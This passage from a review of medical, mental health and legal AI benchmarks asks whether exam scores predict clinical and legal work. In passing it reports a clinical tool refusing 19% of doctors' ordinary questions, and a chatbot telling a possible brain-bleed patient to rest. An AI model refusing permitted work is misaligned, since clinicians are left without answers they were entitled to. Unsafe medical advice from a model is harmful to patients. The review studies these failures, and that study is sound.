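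When answer options were available, access to findings restored only about 6 of the 28 points lost. GPT-4o averaged 18 messages per interview when it could see the options, compared with 23 when it could not. It may have settled on a plausible option before asking for enough information. If so, answer options can help a model on a written exam but lead it to end an interview too early.

Sangwon and colleagues also tested ten neurosurgery residents. In interviews without answer options, the residents got 70% right and GPT-4o got 28%. But this comparison used only four questions, two of them with images, and GPT-4o did unusually badly on them. Across all such interviews, it scored 62% on text questions and 37% on image questions. With answer options, the residents and GPT-4o did about equally well.

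Neither study tested enough models to show whether the ones with the best exam scores also do best in interviews. The models are also old, and a newer system has done far better at a similar task. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared Microsoft's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

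Language models are therefore not inherently weak at gathering information. The physicians' scores also show that a raw percentage can mislead. A model that got 45% of the very hard cases right would seem weak next to its exam score, but it would have beaten the physicians, who had presumably all passed their licensing exams. But the study compares one system with people, so it doesn't show whether exam scores would have identified that system as the best choice.

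### When a person uses the model's advice

The University of Oxford (2026) describes a randomised trial in which members of the public had to understand a model's advice and act on it, which simulated patients don't have to do. Nearly 1,300 online participants received medical scenarios written by doctors and had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do. The scenarios included a young man with a severe headache after a night out with friends and a new mother who constantly felt out of breath.

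The trial tested whether three language models could help participants. Only a third of participants identified the condition using a chatbot, according to the Australian news agency AAP. When two men asked about a brain bleed, the chatbot urged one to get medical help immediately and told the other to rest in a quiet room.

These results depend on the person as well as the model. Someone with a headache might not mention how suddenly it started, whereas an exam vignette would include that detail if the answer depended on it. The person might also misread good advice or ignore it. A model that can solve the written case may therefore leave its user with the wrong answer. The participants were also working from scenarios, and people might describe their own symptoms better or worse than symptoms they have read about.

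Adam Mahdi, an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that standardised tests alone cannot show whether language models are safe for public use. He said the models need testing with diverse, real users, just as new drugs need clinical trials.

Doctors don't always benefit from a capable model either. Gong and colleagues cite randomised trials in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone made better diagnoses. A model's high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a doctor will do with its help.

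### Potential harm in real consultations

Exams also rarely test whether a model can think of an action that nobody has suggested to it. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) designed a benchmark on which this ability matters a great deal. Its 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice about a patient. The cases cover ten specialties, and the researchers altered details to protect the patients' identities.

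For each case, the researchers compiled a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions, judging whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how much harm could result from taking or omitting it. The researchers also made 1,000 variants of the cases by adding details that shouldn't change the advice, such as an unrelated past illness.

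In the 2026 revision of the study, the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

The harm is hypothetical, since no patient received the advice. The grading program was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. A doctor who read the advice with some judgment might avoid many of these errors. Recommending nothing at all would cause more potential harm than the advice of any of the models.

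Wu and colleagues published a first version in December 2025, which is more useful on the question of prediction. It tested 31 models and gave each one three scores:

- Safety measures how well a model avoids harm, with severe harm counting most.
- Completeness is the share of cases in which it recommends every highly appropriate action.
- Restraint measures how well it avoids actions whose benefit the physicians considered uncertain.

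The researchers compared these scores with results on five public benchmarks. Only three of the 15 correlations were statistically significant.

| NOHARM score | Public benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions | 0.61 |
| Safety | LMArena, where users choose between models' answers | 0.64 |
| Restraint | MedQA | 0.51 |

The abstract describes the two Safety correlations as links with "existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks", but neither GPQA-Diamond nor LMArena is a medical exam. MedQA is the only medical exam in the comparison. Its correlation with Safety was not significant, but with at most 31 models and a correction for 15 comparisons, the researchers could easily have missed a correlation of 0.4. Even if all 31 models had scores, the 95% interval for GPQA-Diamond's correlation with Safety runs from about 0.33 to 0.79,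 so the data don't show that MedQA is a worse guide to safety than GPQA-Diamond.

The link between MedQA and Restraint might even mislead a buyer. A model that recommends very little will seldom suggest anything doubtful, but it will often leave out something necessary. For example, o3-mini had the highest Restraint score, 69%, and the lowest Completeness score, 28%. Across 177 models and combinations of models, the two scores correlated at −0.69. Omissions made up 77% of the severely harmful errors, so preferring restrained models could make the most common kind of severe error more likely.

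Of the five general-purpose models that Thapa and colleagues tested on medical exam questions, o4-mini scored highest on both knowledge and reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 came second on both. On NOHARM, o4-mini was one of the two worst models, with about 40 severely harmful errors over the 100 cases. DeepSeek-R1 was among the five best, which each made between 12 and 15. Anyone who chose between these two by exam score would have picked the one that made more severely harmful errors. Brevity is probably not the whole explanation, because the number of actions a model recommended had almost no correlation with its number of harmful errors.

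The best models nevertheless did well compared with physicians. Ten internal medicine physicians worked on 30 of the cases without AI, and the strongest model scored about 10 percentage points higher than they did on Safety. A Safety score of 70% is well below an exam score of 95%, but it is above the physicians' average on Safety.

The 2026 revision added a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, with different levels of access to AI. AI assistance improved their plans, which it had not done in the earlier trials with GPT-4. But many physicians made little use of it, and those who consulted the assistant, GPT-5.4, sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, it often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher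 than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's.

### The same systems on an exam, a rubric and doctors' questions

To find out whether exam scores rank systems correctly, researchers need to test the same systems on both exams and more realistic work. A team at NYU Langone Health did this in *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They compared three general-purpose models with two products designed for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

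The systems answered 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 questions that doctors had asked the hospital's own GPT system in their daily work. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the doctors' questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The table shows the scores Dennstädt reported in *Medicine*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
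|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

MedQA scores ranked the five systems in the same order as the physicians' ratings. The HealthBench ranking differed only in placing GPT-5.2 above Gemini. MedQA scores correlated with the physicians' ratings at 0.84, slightly below the 0.90 for HealthBench. With only five systems, the interval for the 0.84 runs from −0.18 to 0.99, but this is still one of the more favourable results for exam scores.

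The exam did understate one important difference, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence. Claude answered only three more of the 500 MedQA questions correctly, which could easily be luck, but it scored 14 points higher on HealthBench. In the physicians' ratings it led by 0.28, almost three times the gap between the best and worst general-purpose models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general-purpose models also did better than the clinical tools on most individual questions.

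The gap between exam and HealthBench scores also varied. It was 6 points for GPT-5.2 and 27 for each of the clinical tools, so no single correction would turn an exam score into a HealthBench score. GPT-5.2's 88.0 is also well above the 60% reported in the review by Gong and colleagues. Different question samples and grading methods may explain part of that rise, but the gap reported in the review is probably out of date for the strongest models.

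Some features of the NYU study may have favoured the general-purpose models. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, peer reviewers objected that these models had probably trained on the answers to the MedQA and HealthBench questions, so the researchers added the doctors' questions. But those doctors had chosen to ask a GPT system, so their questions may suit such systems better than the average clinical question does. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that the ratings would favour general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. UpToDate Expert AI also refused to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general-purpose models.

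The makers of both clinical tools rejected the findings. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, who led the study, defended the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

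Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about clinical tools, several of which scored higher than the leading general-purpose models in the 2026 revision of NOHARM. Spichak also describes a preprint in which OpenEvidence did better than general-purpose models, although the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

The disagreement may come partly from the tasks. NOHARM scores a full management plan and penalises each important action that is missing, while the NYU physicians gave answers overall ratings, including for clarity. Instructions also matter, since general-purpose models needed a prompt asking for a complete plan to do their best on NOHARM, but the clinical tools did not. The studies also tested different products and versions.

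If clinical tools do beat general-purpose models at one kind of case work and lose to them at another, an exam score can't predict both rankings, and a buyer would first have to decide which kind of work matters. In the NYU study, MedQA scores agreed with the physicians' ratings, but someone who wanted complete management plans might have chosen the wrong system by relying on those same scores.

None of these tests measures what happens to patients. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 761 studies of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Researchers cannot calculate how well exam scores predict those outcomes until they have measured them for several systems.

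## Counselling and psychiatry: from exam questions to clients

Psychiatrists and counsellors rarely have a scan or blood test to help check a diagnosis, as doctors in many other fields do, and much of the treatment they give is conversation. This makes it harder to define a good case score, and so more tempting to rely on exams. Several studies have given the same models both exam questions and tasks closer to clinical work.

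### Five models and eleven residents

In one direct comparison from February 2024, Bang, Jung and colleagues gave five models and 11 psychiatry residents 95 multiple-choice knowledge questions and 21 cases to diagnose (*Promises and pitfalls of large language models in psychiatric diagnosis*, 2025). Both sets came from books that accompany the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual.

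A case can have more than one correct diagnosis, so the researchers used an F1 score. This combines the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct with the share of the correct diagnoses that the model gives. If a case has one correct diagnosis and the model gives it along with a wrong one, those shares are 50% and 100%, and F1 is 67%.

| | Knowledge (accuracy) | Diagnosis (F1) |
|---|---|---|
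| GPT-4 | 85.05% | 63.41% |
| Residents | 62.01% | 47.43% |
| Residents shown GPT-4's answers | 81.63% | 60.15% |

GPT-4 beat the residents and the four other models (Llama 2, Mixtral, Vicuna and Gemma) on both tasks, so the best model on knowledge was also the best at diagnosis. Bang and colleagues show the other four models' scores only in a bar chart, which can't be read precisely enough to calculate a reliable correlation. GPT-4 scored 22 points lower on diagnosis than on knowledge, but the residents also scored lower on diagnosis and the two tasks use different scales, so the drop isn't evidence of a weakness peculiar to models.

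GPT-4 mistakenly combined disorders that exclude each other, such as major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, in 30% of its diagnoses, while the residents did so in under 1% of theirs. A buyer would not have learned about this problem from GPT-4's two main scores, which were both higher than the residents'.

The residents then reconsidered the questions on which they had disagreed with GPT-4, and adopted its answers much more readily on knowledge than on cases. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, their overlap with GPT-4 rose from 0.46 to 0.87 on knowledge and from 0.26 to 0.42 on diagnosis.

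### Knowing a therapy and understanding a client

Diagnosis is only the start of a counsellor's work. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the therapist helps a client notice and test the thoughts behind their distress. *CBT-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has separate tests of knowledge of the therapy, understanding of a client's thinking and replies to a client.

The knowledge test has 220 multiple-choice questions from graduate social work exams and CBT experts. About 42% cover basic concepts and 18% are short case studies, so it tests more than recall. For the second level, experts took descriptions of a situation and the writer's thoughts from online posts. One writer's wedding was postponed because the partner's parents wanted him to build them a house, and the writer concluded that the parents hated them. The model has to name the thinking errors, which here include mind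 reading. In two other tasks, it identifies the client's core beliefs about themselves, first from three broad types (helpless, unlovable and worthless) and then from 19 narrower ones.

| Model | Knowledge (accuracy) | Thinking errors (F1) | 3 core beliefs (F1) | 19 core beliefs (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.0 | 43.3 | 75.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94.1 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7 | 43.9 | 75.8 | 55.4 |
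| Gemma 2 9B | 90.0 | 40.1 | 80.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 | 44.1 | 82.5 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 45.3 | 72.5 | 47.9 |
| Human experts | 90.7 | 49.1 | 77.6 | 54.6 |

Knowledge scores correlate at 0.93 with scores on the 19 core beliefs, at about 0 with those on the three core beliefs, and at −0.43 with those on thinking errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not by itself improve their understanding of clients. But the correlations are based on six models, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.51 to 0.99 for the 19 core beliefs and from −0.92 to 0.59 for thinking errors.

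The two low correlations probably reflect the tests more than the models. On the thinking-errors test, which has only 146 cases, all six models score within about 5 points of one another, so chance could easily decide their order. On the test with three core beliefs, experts marked an average of 1.9 beliefs as present in each case. A model that ticked all three every time would therefore get an F1 of about 78%, as good as the human experts and better than three of the six models. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest score, found 94% of the correct beliefs, which suggests that it ticked a lot of boxes. Doing so lowers the score more on the test with 19 beliefs, and there the better-informed models did better.

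For the third level, three of the models replied to 156 statements by imaginary clients, taken from a book of training exercises for therapists. An expert compared each reply with the book's own on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). Llama 3.1 405B averaged −0.01, Llama 3.1 8B −0.22 and GPT-4o −0.32. Zhang and colleagues say that all three lag well behind the human replies, but the expert rated Llama 3.1 405B's replies about equal to the book's on average.

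GPT-4o came last even though it had scored 16 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on knowledge. It tended to correct clients and to challenge them in technical CBT language. Knowing the terms may have made this easier. But one expert rated nearly all the replies, and another might have minded the terminology less.

### Exam scores of up to 96%, and a habit of validating

Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, used the same 220 questions but had models hold whole conversations. They classed replies mainly by three strategies: acknowledging the client's feelings (validation and reflection), helping the client examine a belief (Socratic questioning), and offering another way of seeing the situation.

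In a preliminary study, human experts rated how well four models' replies carried out the chosen strategy. GPT-5.1 also judged what share of replies were appropriate when the models had no special guidance.

| Model | Exam score | Experts' rating (1 to 5) | Replies that validate or reflect | Appropriate, according to GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 96.0% | 3.53 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
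| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.9% | 3.94 | 37.9% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.5% | 4.11 | 54.5% | 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 3.80 | 56.3% | 37.8% |

The model with the best exam score got the worst rating from the experts and used Socratic questioning in only 7% of its replies. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that the highest-scoring model is the best therapist, but much weaker evidence of a general negative link. The correlation between exam scores and experts' ratings is −0.53, but with four models the confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.88. Only the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was statistically significant.

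The models were also prompted differently for the replies the experts rated. Gemma and Mistral drafted a reply for each strategy and picked the best, while DeepSeek and GPT-OSS reasoned towards a single reply. GPT-5.1's scores in the last column are for replies that every model wrote from the same plain prompt, and they have a correlation of 0.36 with the exam scores. The correlation is 0.61 with a second AI judge's scores. The sign of the correlation depends on who marks the replies and how the models were prompted.

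Sinha and colleagues dropped DeepSeek, the top exam scorer, from their main experiment, so the results can't show how it would have done. The other three models each held 14 ten-turn conversations with clients played by GPT-4o-mini. The clients' problems came from role-plays by professional therapists. This time, every model drafted one reply for each strategy and chose among them.

According to the paper, all the models remained biased towards validation, but its counts show this only for GPT-OSS and Mistral, which chose validation in 115 and 90 of 140 turns respectively. Gemma chose Socratic questioning in 109 turns and validation in only 30. Some of Gemma's questions probably began with a validating sentence, since reviewers often saw both strategies in its replies, but validation was not its default.

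The researchers also measured how far the guidance moved the models from their usual replies, and found an effect of only 1.2% to 1.3%. Their measure is

*F* = *w*Δ² / (*d* + *ε*)

where *w* is the weight of the chosen strategy, Δ is the change in the reply's distance from the client's words, *d* is its distance from the model's usual replies, and *ε* allows for small changes in the prompt. Squaring Δ makes the result small almost automatically. If the distance changes by 0.1, *w* is 1 and the bottom of the fraction is 0.5, *F* is just 2%. A low percentage here is therefore poor evidence that the guidance failed.

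The criticisms of models in the two CBT studies are nearly opposite. Sinha and colleagues want models to validate less and question more, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that models challenged clients too much and affirmed them too little. In one exercise, a client is frustrated at having said hello to only one person at an event. Llama 3.1 405B asked what had held the client back. The book's reply treated the greeting as progress and asked what it had been like. Both replies are recognisable CBT, and the skill is in judging which one this client needs now.

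An exam can test that judgment, but a single reply shows little about how a model would adapt over an hour. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* (2026) warns that tests using isolated questions and single turns may overestimate models' competence.

### Five competencies in one counselling exam

The US licensing exam for mental health counsellors is built around cases. CCE's *Examination Specifications*, which take effect in July 2027, describe it as testing whether candidates can apply knowledge to clinical case studies. Nguyen, Taher and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 questions on 138 cases from mock versions of this exam for *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?* Their benchmark, CounselingBench, has no separate recall score, but it shows whether models that are good at one part of case work are also good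 at another.

| Competency | Questions | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, assessment and diagnosis | 460 | 80.8% | 73.0% |
| Treatment planning | 253 | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| Counselling skills and interventions | 599 | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| Professional practice and ethics | 274 | 74.9% | 69.9% |
| Core counselling attributes | 23 | 60.8% | 65.0% |

Both models scored above the approximate pass mark of 63% overall. Across all 22 models, scores on assessment and diagnosis correlate at 0.97 with scores on counselling skills, but at only 0.65 with scores on core attributes, which include awareness of how one's own beliefs affect a client. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models struggle with questions that require empathy and nuance.

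That may be true, but 23 questions are too few to establish it. GPT-4o's deficit against Llama on core attributes is about one question. The models' scores on this part have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, and chance error alone would produce about 10. That implies a reliability of roughly 0.3, so even a perfect underlying link would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.55. The actual correlation was 0.65, which gives no reason to think that core attributes are a separate ability.

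CounselingBench also bears on the claim about shared gains. Of the 13 models with extra medical training, ten scored lower than the general models they came from, and the average loss across all 13 pairs was 4.2 percentage points. Extra medical training therefore did not generally improve performance on counselling questions, though a different training set might have.

The wrong answers suggest why. Three experts examined 100 mistakes each by Llama 3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model.

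| Cause of the mistake | Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong knowledge | 46 | 29 |
| Misreading the case | 21 | 36 |
| Faulty logic | 33 | 35 |

Almost half of Llama's mistakes on these case questions came from gaps in knowledge, which is a reason to expect recall scores to predict case scores to some extent. The medical model made fewer such mistakes but misread the case more often. Nguyen and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Recalculating from their counts gives about once in 50, which is still fairly good evidence that the two models fail in different ways.

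### Psychiatry questions in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do so well on psychiatry questions that their scores on recall tests barely differ. Çelik, Özer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatry Training*, tested nine models in October 2025 on 100 multiple-choice questions. Twenty-five followed the style of the Turkish specialisation exam and mostly required recall. Another 25 were official sample questions from the US medical licensing exam, typically with a short vignette. The researchers wrote the other 50 to combine diagnosis, treatment and clinical nuance. Each model took the test five times.

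| Model | Turkish style (recall) | US exam (vignettes) | Researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 98.4% | 83.2% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 96.0% | 80.0% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek | 95.2% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.8% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
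| Grok 3 | 88.8% | 73.6% | 87.2% |

Every model scored lower on the vignettes than on the recall questions, by 12 points on average. The correlation between the two scores is 0.26 (interval −0.49 to 0.79), and it drops to −0.44 without Grok 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every recall question right in all five sessions, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it by 12 points on the vignettes.

The 25 vignettes are probably too few to show whether recall predicts case work in psychiatry. The researchers' own questions, which they also meant to test clinical reasoning, correlate at 0.71 with the recall questions but at −0.03 with the vignettes. If both sets of applied questions measured case analysis well, they should correlate with each other. Asking each vignette five times shows how consistent a model is but adds no new cases, and a model that reliably gets one vignette wrong loses 4 points. Models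 also score near the maximum on the recall questions.

Çelik and colleagues warn that success on such exam questions isn't the same as clinical expertise, which also takes contextual judgment and interpersonal skill. They see the models as study aids for students and residents.

*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that replaces many of the multiple-choice questions with written answers. It sorts 5,188 items from psychiatry textbooks and casebooks into 11 tasks.

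| Task | Items | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,353 | Choose one of four or five options |
| Matching questions | 277 sets, also split into 1,037 single items | Match several vignettes to one list of options |
| Exam simulations | 600 | Answer a mixture of the two formats above |
| Diagnosis | 467 | Diagnose a patient from a vignette |
| Classification | 418 | Assign a case to standard categories |
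| Management plan | 337 | Plan a patient's care step by step |
| Definitions and concepts | 326 | Explain terms such as "thought withdrawal" |
| Treatment | 258 | Choose a treatment |
| Clinical approach | 56 | Explain what to investigate first, and why |
| Sequential questions | 32 | Work through one case from diagnosis to prognosis |
| Treatment follow-up | 27 | Adjust treatment as new information arrives |

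The total includes the matching questions twice, once in sets and once singly. It also obscures how few items test the work most like continuing care. Fouda and colleagues report substantial weaknesses in follow-up and management, but the follow-up task has only 27 items.

The definitions and management plans are useful to compare because the models answer both in their own words and the same AI judge marks both. Five medical models average 79% on definitions and 75% on plans. In this small sample, models that scored higher on definitions also tended to score higher on plans, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation falls to 0.70 without JSL-MedLlama, which did much worse than the rest on both.

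However, the judge, a Llama model, scores how closely an answer matches the textbook's. That works well for definitions, since terms like "thought withdrawal" have settled meanings. But a model could lose marks for a sensible management plan that differs from the textbook's.

### When experts disagree about the answer

Answer keys usually hide this problem. CPsyExam, for example, accepts only "inner conflict" for the man on the footbridge, even though the vignette partly supports other options. The mental health studies that compared experts' judgments found a lot of disagreement. New experts who repeated Zhang and colleagues' labelling of thinking errors reached an F1 of only 49% against the original labels. Two psychiatrists who sorted Nguyen and colleagues' questions by competency agreed on just 52% of them.

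Sinha and colleagues asked eight reviewers, including psychology professors and students, whether to keep a model's reply, replace it with one of its alternatives or reject them all. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.02 and 0.12 for the three models' conversations. If reviewers agree this little, the ranking of models may depend heavily on who the reviewers are.

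*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) presents MENTAT, a set of 203 questions with five options each, built by nine US clinicians. The questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one right answer. The other 57 cover triage (how urgently a patient needs care, and where) and documentation (how to record or bill for a visit), and they deliberately have several plausible answers so that the test includes disagreement.

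For these 57 questions, eight clinicians rated how valid each option was from 0 to 100, with an average of 11.5 sets of ratings per question. The researchers then estimated a strength *β* for each option, such that the probability of a clinician preferring option *i* to option *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*β*<sub>j</sub> − *β*<sub>i</sub></sup>)

Two equally strong options each win half the time, and an option whose strength is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of the time. The full version also adjusts for clinicians who rate more strictly or leniently than others. The model then converts the strengths into five preference shares that add up to 100%. Lamparth and colleagues kept even the questions with almost no agreement among clinicians, because they wanted to capture that ambiguity.

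| Task | All 21 models | OpenAI and Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 77% | 91% |
| Treatment | 74% | 92% |
| Monitoring | 65% | 79% |
| Triage | 51% | 48% |
| Documentation | 44% | 46% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models, which date from 2024, scored 14 to 18 points above the overall average on the first three tasks but had no such lead on triage and documentation. Someone who chose a model by its diagnosis score would have gained little or nothing on the ambiguous questions.

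According to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work on MENTAT, high accuracy on standardised tests doesn't necessarily lead to accurate clinical decisions. MENTAT supports this only indirectly, since it has no recall section and is itself multiple choice. Some of its documentation questions require US billing codes, so a model could fail them because it doesn't know a rule. The clearest evidence comes from MMedS-Llama-3-8B. Further training on clinical tasks had given this model good results on medical benchmarks such as MedQA, but it did no better on MENTAT than the general model Lamparth and colleagues compared it with.

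A score near 50% is also harder to interpret when clinicians disagree. Suppose their preference shares for five options are 50%, 30%, 20%, 0% and 0%, and only the first option earns the point. A model that chose in the same proportions as the clinicians would be right half the time. A model that knew the answer to half of the questions and made dangerous choices on the rest would get the same score.

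Disagreement also makes case scores less reliable, which lowers their correlation with any other score. Suppose several models choose a defensible answer 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a test of 25 questions accepts every defensible answer, its chance error is 8 points and its reliability is 100/(100 + 64), or 0.61. Suppose instead that each question has two equally defensible answers but the key accepts only one, and models that find a defensible answer pick either one at random. The average score falls to 40%, the standard deviation between models halves to 5 points, and chance error rises to 9.8 points. Reliability drops to 25/(25 + 96), or 0.21.

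A perfect recall test whose true correlation with case skill was 1 would then correlate with the case scores at only 0.45, compared with 0.78 under the more generous key. A weak link between knowledge and case scores in mental health could therefore come partly from the marking. Models probably don't choose at random between defensible answers. A model whose answers match the key writer's clinical style would have an advantage on every question, and a longer test would not remove it.

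Case scores can also change with details that should make no difference. When Lamparth and colleagues varied only the patient's gender, average accuracy on monitoring was 81% for men and 71% for women. Accuracy on diagnosis was almost the same for both. Recall questions have no patient, so their scores can't reveal this kind of inconsistency.

Marking ambiguous cases by preference shares would be fairer, because a model could earn partial credit for an answer that many clinicians accept. A test could also compare a model's confidence in each option with the clinicians' shares. Lamparth and colleagues suggest measures of this kind, but the necessary probabilities weren't available for most of the closed models. The published comparison therefore uses plain accuracy, which treats a narrow preference among clinicians the same as a unanimous one.

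## Law, finance and other paid professional work

Unlike psychiatric cases, legal cases usually end in a recorded decision, so researchers can mark some legal questions against what the court decided. Two Chinese legal benchmarks use such records and score memorising the law separately from applying it, which makes them a useful check on the health results.

### Chinese law, 2023 and 2024

*LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sorted 20 tasks into three levels adapted from Bloom's taxonomy: memorising, understanding and applying legal knowledge. It tested 51 models, all now old. GPT-4 did best overall, scoring 35% on memorising and 54% on applying, whereas models in most health studies scored higher on recalling facts than on applying them.

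That reversal is weak evidence because scores on the two kinds of task aren't comparable. In one of the two memorising tasks, the model must recite an article of law given its number. A program scores how much of the wording matches, and GPT-4 got 15%. In two of the eight applying tasks, the model must give a prison term, and a rough guess can earn most of the marks. Baichuan-7B scored about 76% on both, although it got only 2% of the multiple-choice recall questions right.

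Two of the tasks allow a fairer comparison. Both use four-option questions with one right answer from JEC-QA, a collection based on China's legal qualifying exam. One task tests basic legal knowledge and the other uses cases. In one case question, a tourist from Guangdong who knows a little Tibetan injures another tourist in a quarrel over tickets to the Potala Palace. Candidates must choose the language the Lhasa police should use to question him, and the keyed answer is Tibetan. As with the MedQA question about SOD1, someone who doesn't know the rule mostly has to guess.

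| Models compared | Correlation between recall and case questions |
|---|---|
| All 51 | 0.97 |
| The 11 above 25% on recall | 0.80 |
| The same 11 without GPT-4 | 0.42 |

The first correlation is inflated in the same way as CPsyExam's. Forty models scored below the guessing rate of 25% on recall, many of them close to zero, probably because they often gave no answer the marking program could read. Range restriction can explain much of the later fall in correlation. The 11 usable models averaged 36% on recall and 32% on cases, a small drop.

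Fei and colleagues also tested whether supplying the relevant law would help. One version of the prison-term task gave the model the number of the applicable article, and the other gave the full text. Most models did no better with the text, and GPT-4's score fell from 82.6% to 81.9%. This suggests that missing knowledge was not the main obstacle on this task. However, an article typically gives only a range of prison terms, so its text may not help much in choosing a term within that range.

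Extra legal training could raise the applying score without raising the memorising score. ChatLaw-13B, a general model (Ziya-LLaMA-13B) with further training on law, scored 41% on applying, compared with 14% for the original, while its memorising score fell by 1 point. But more than two-thirds of the gain came from the prison-term tasks, on which the original had scored about 1%, presumably because it rarely gave a readable term. *InternLM-Law* (2024) likewise attributes the weak LawBench results of some legal models to trouble following instructions. On the exam's case questions, ChatLaw-13B did slightly worse than Ziya-LLaMA-13B.

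*LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark of 14,150 questions, with everything except the writing tasks converted to multiple choice. Across the 15 best of the 38 models tested, memorising scores correlate at 0.73 with scores on logical inference, the level closest to case analysis. These models averaged 20% on memorising and 40% on inference.

Li and colleagues suggest that poor memorising may be the critical obstacle to higher-level work, although the models did far better on that work than on memorising, perhaps because inference questions often contain the facts a model needs. The memorising tasks also include some obscure material, such as how legal rules have changed over time, on which GPT-4 scored 14%. On two tasks that draw on exam questions, the 15 models averaged 21% for legal concepts and 22% for multi-step reasoning, so whether facts or cases look harder depends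 heavily on which facts the test covers.

### Current models on the same legal tests

*PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran both benchmarks on 14 current general-purpose models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. It also tested eight of them on PoliLegal, 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on records from government hotlines and police reports. Models have to classify and summarise events, extract key information and assess risks. The paper doesn't report correlations, but the following can be calculated from its scores.

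| Scores compared | LexEval | LawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising and applying (14 models) | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Memorising and PoliLegal (8 models) | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Applying and PoliLegal (8 models) | 0.96 | 0.18 |

In LexEval, where "applying" means logical inference, memorisation is an excellent predictor of performance on inference and on the questions based on real records. In LawBench, memorisation seems to predict almost nothing about performance on applying.

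The near-zero correlation between memorising and applying on LawBench (0.08) is mostly due to two of the 14 models. Without the two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the correlation rises to 0.67. Both did well on memorising but had the lowest applying scores, 43% and 46%. The larger version came second of the 14 on LexEval's inference tasks, so it is unlikely to be bad at legal reasoning in general. LawBench's marking programs search for answers in a set form, and the Qwen3.5 models may have lost marks for presenting theirs differently.

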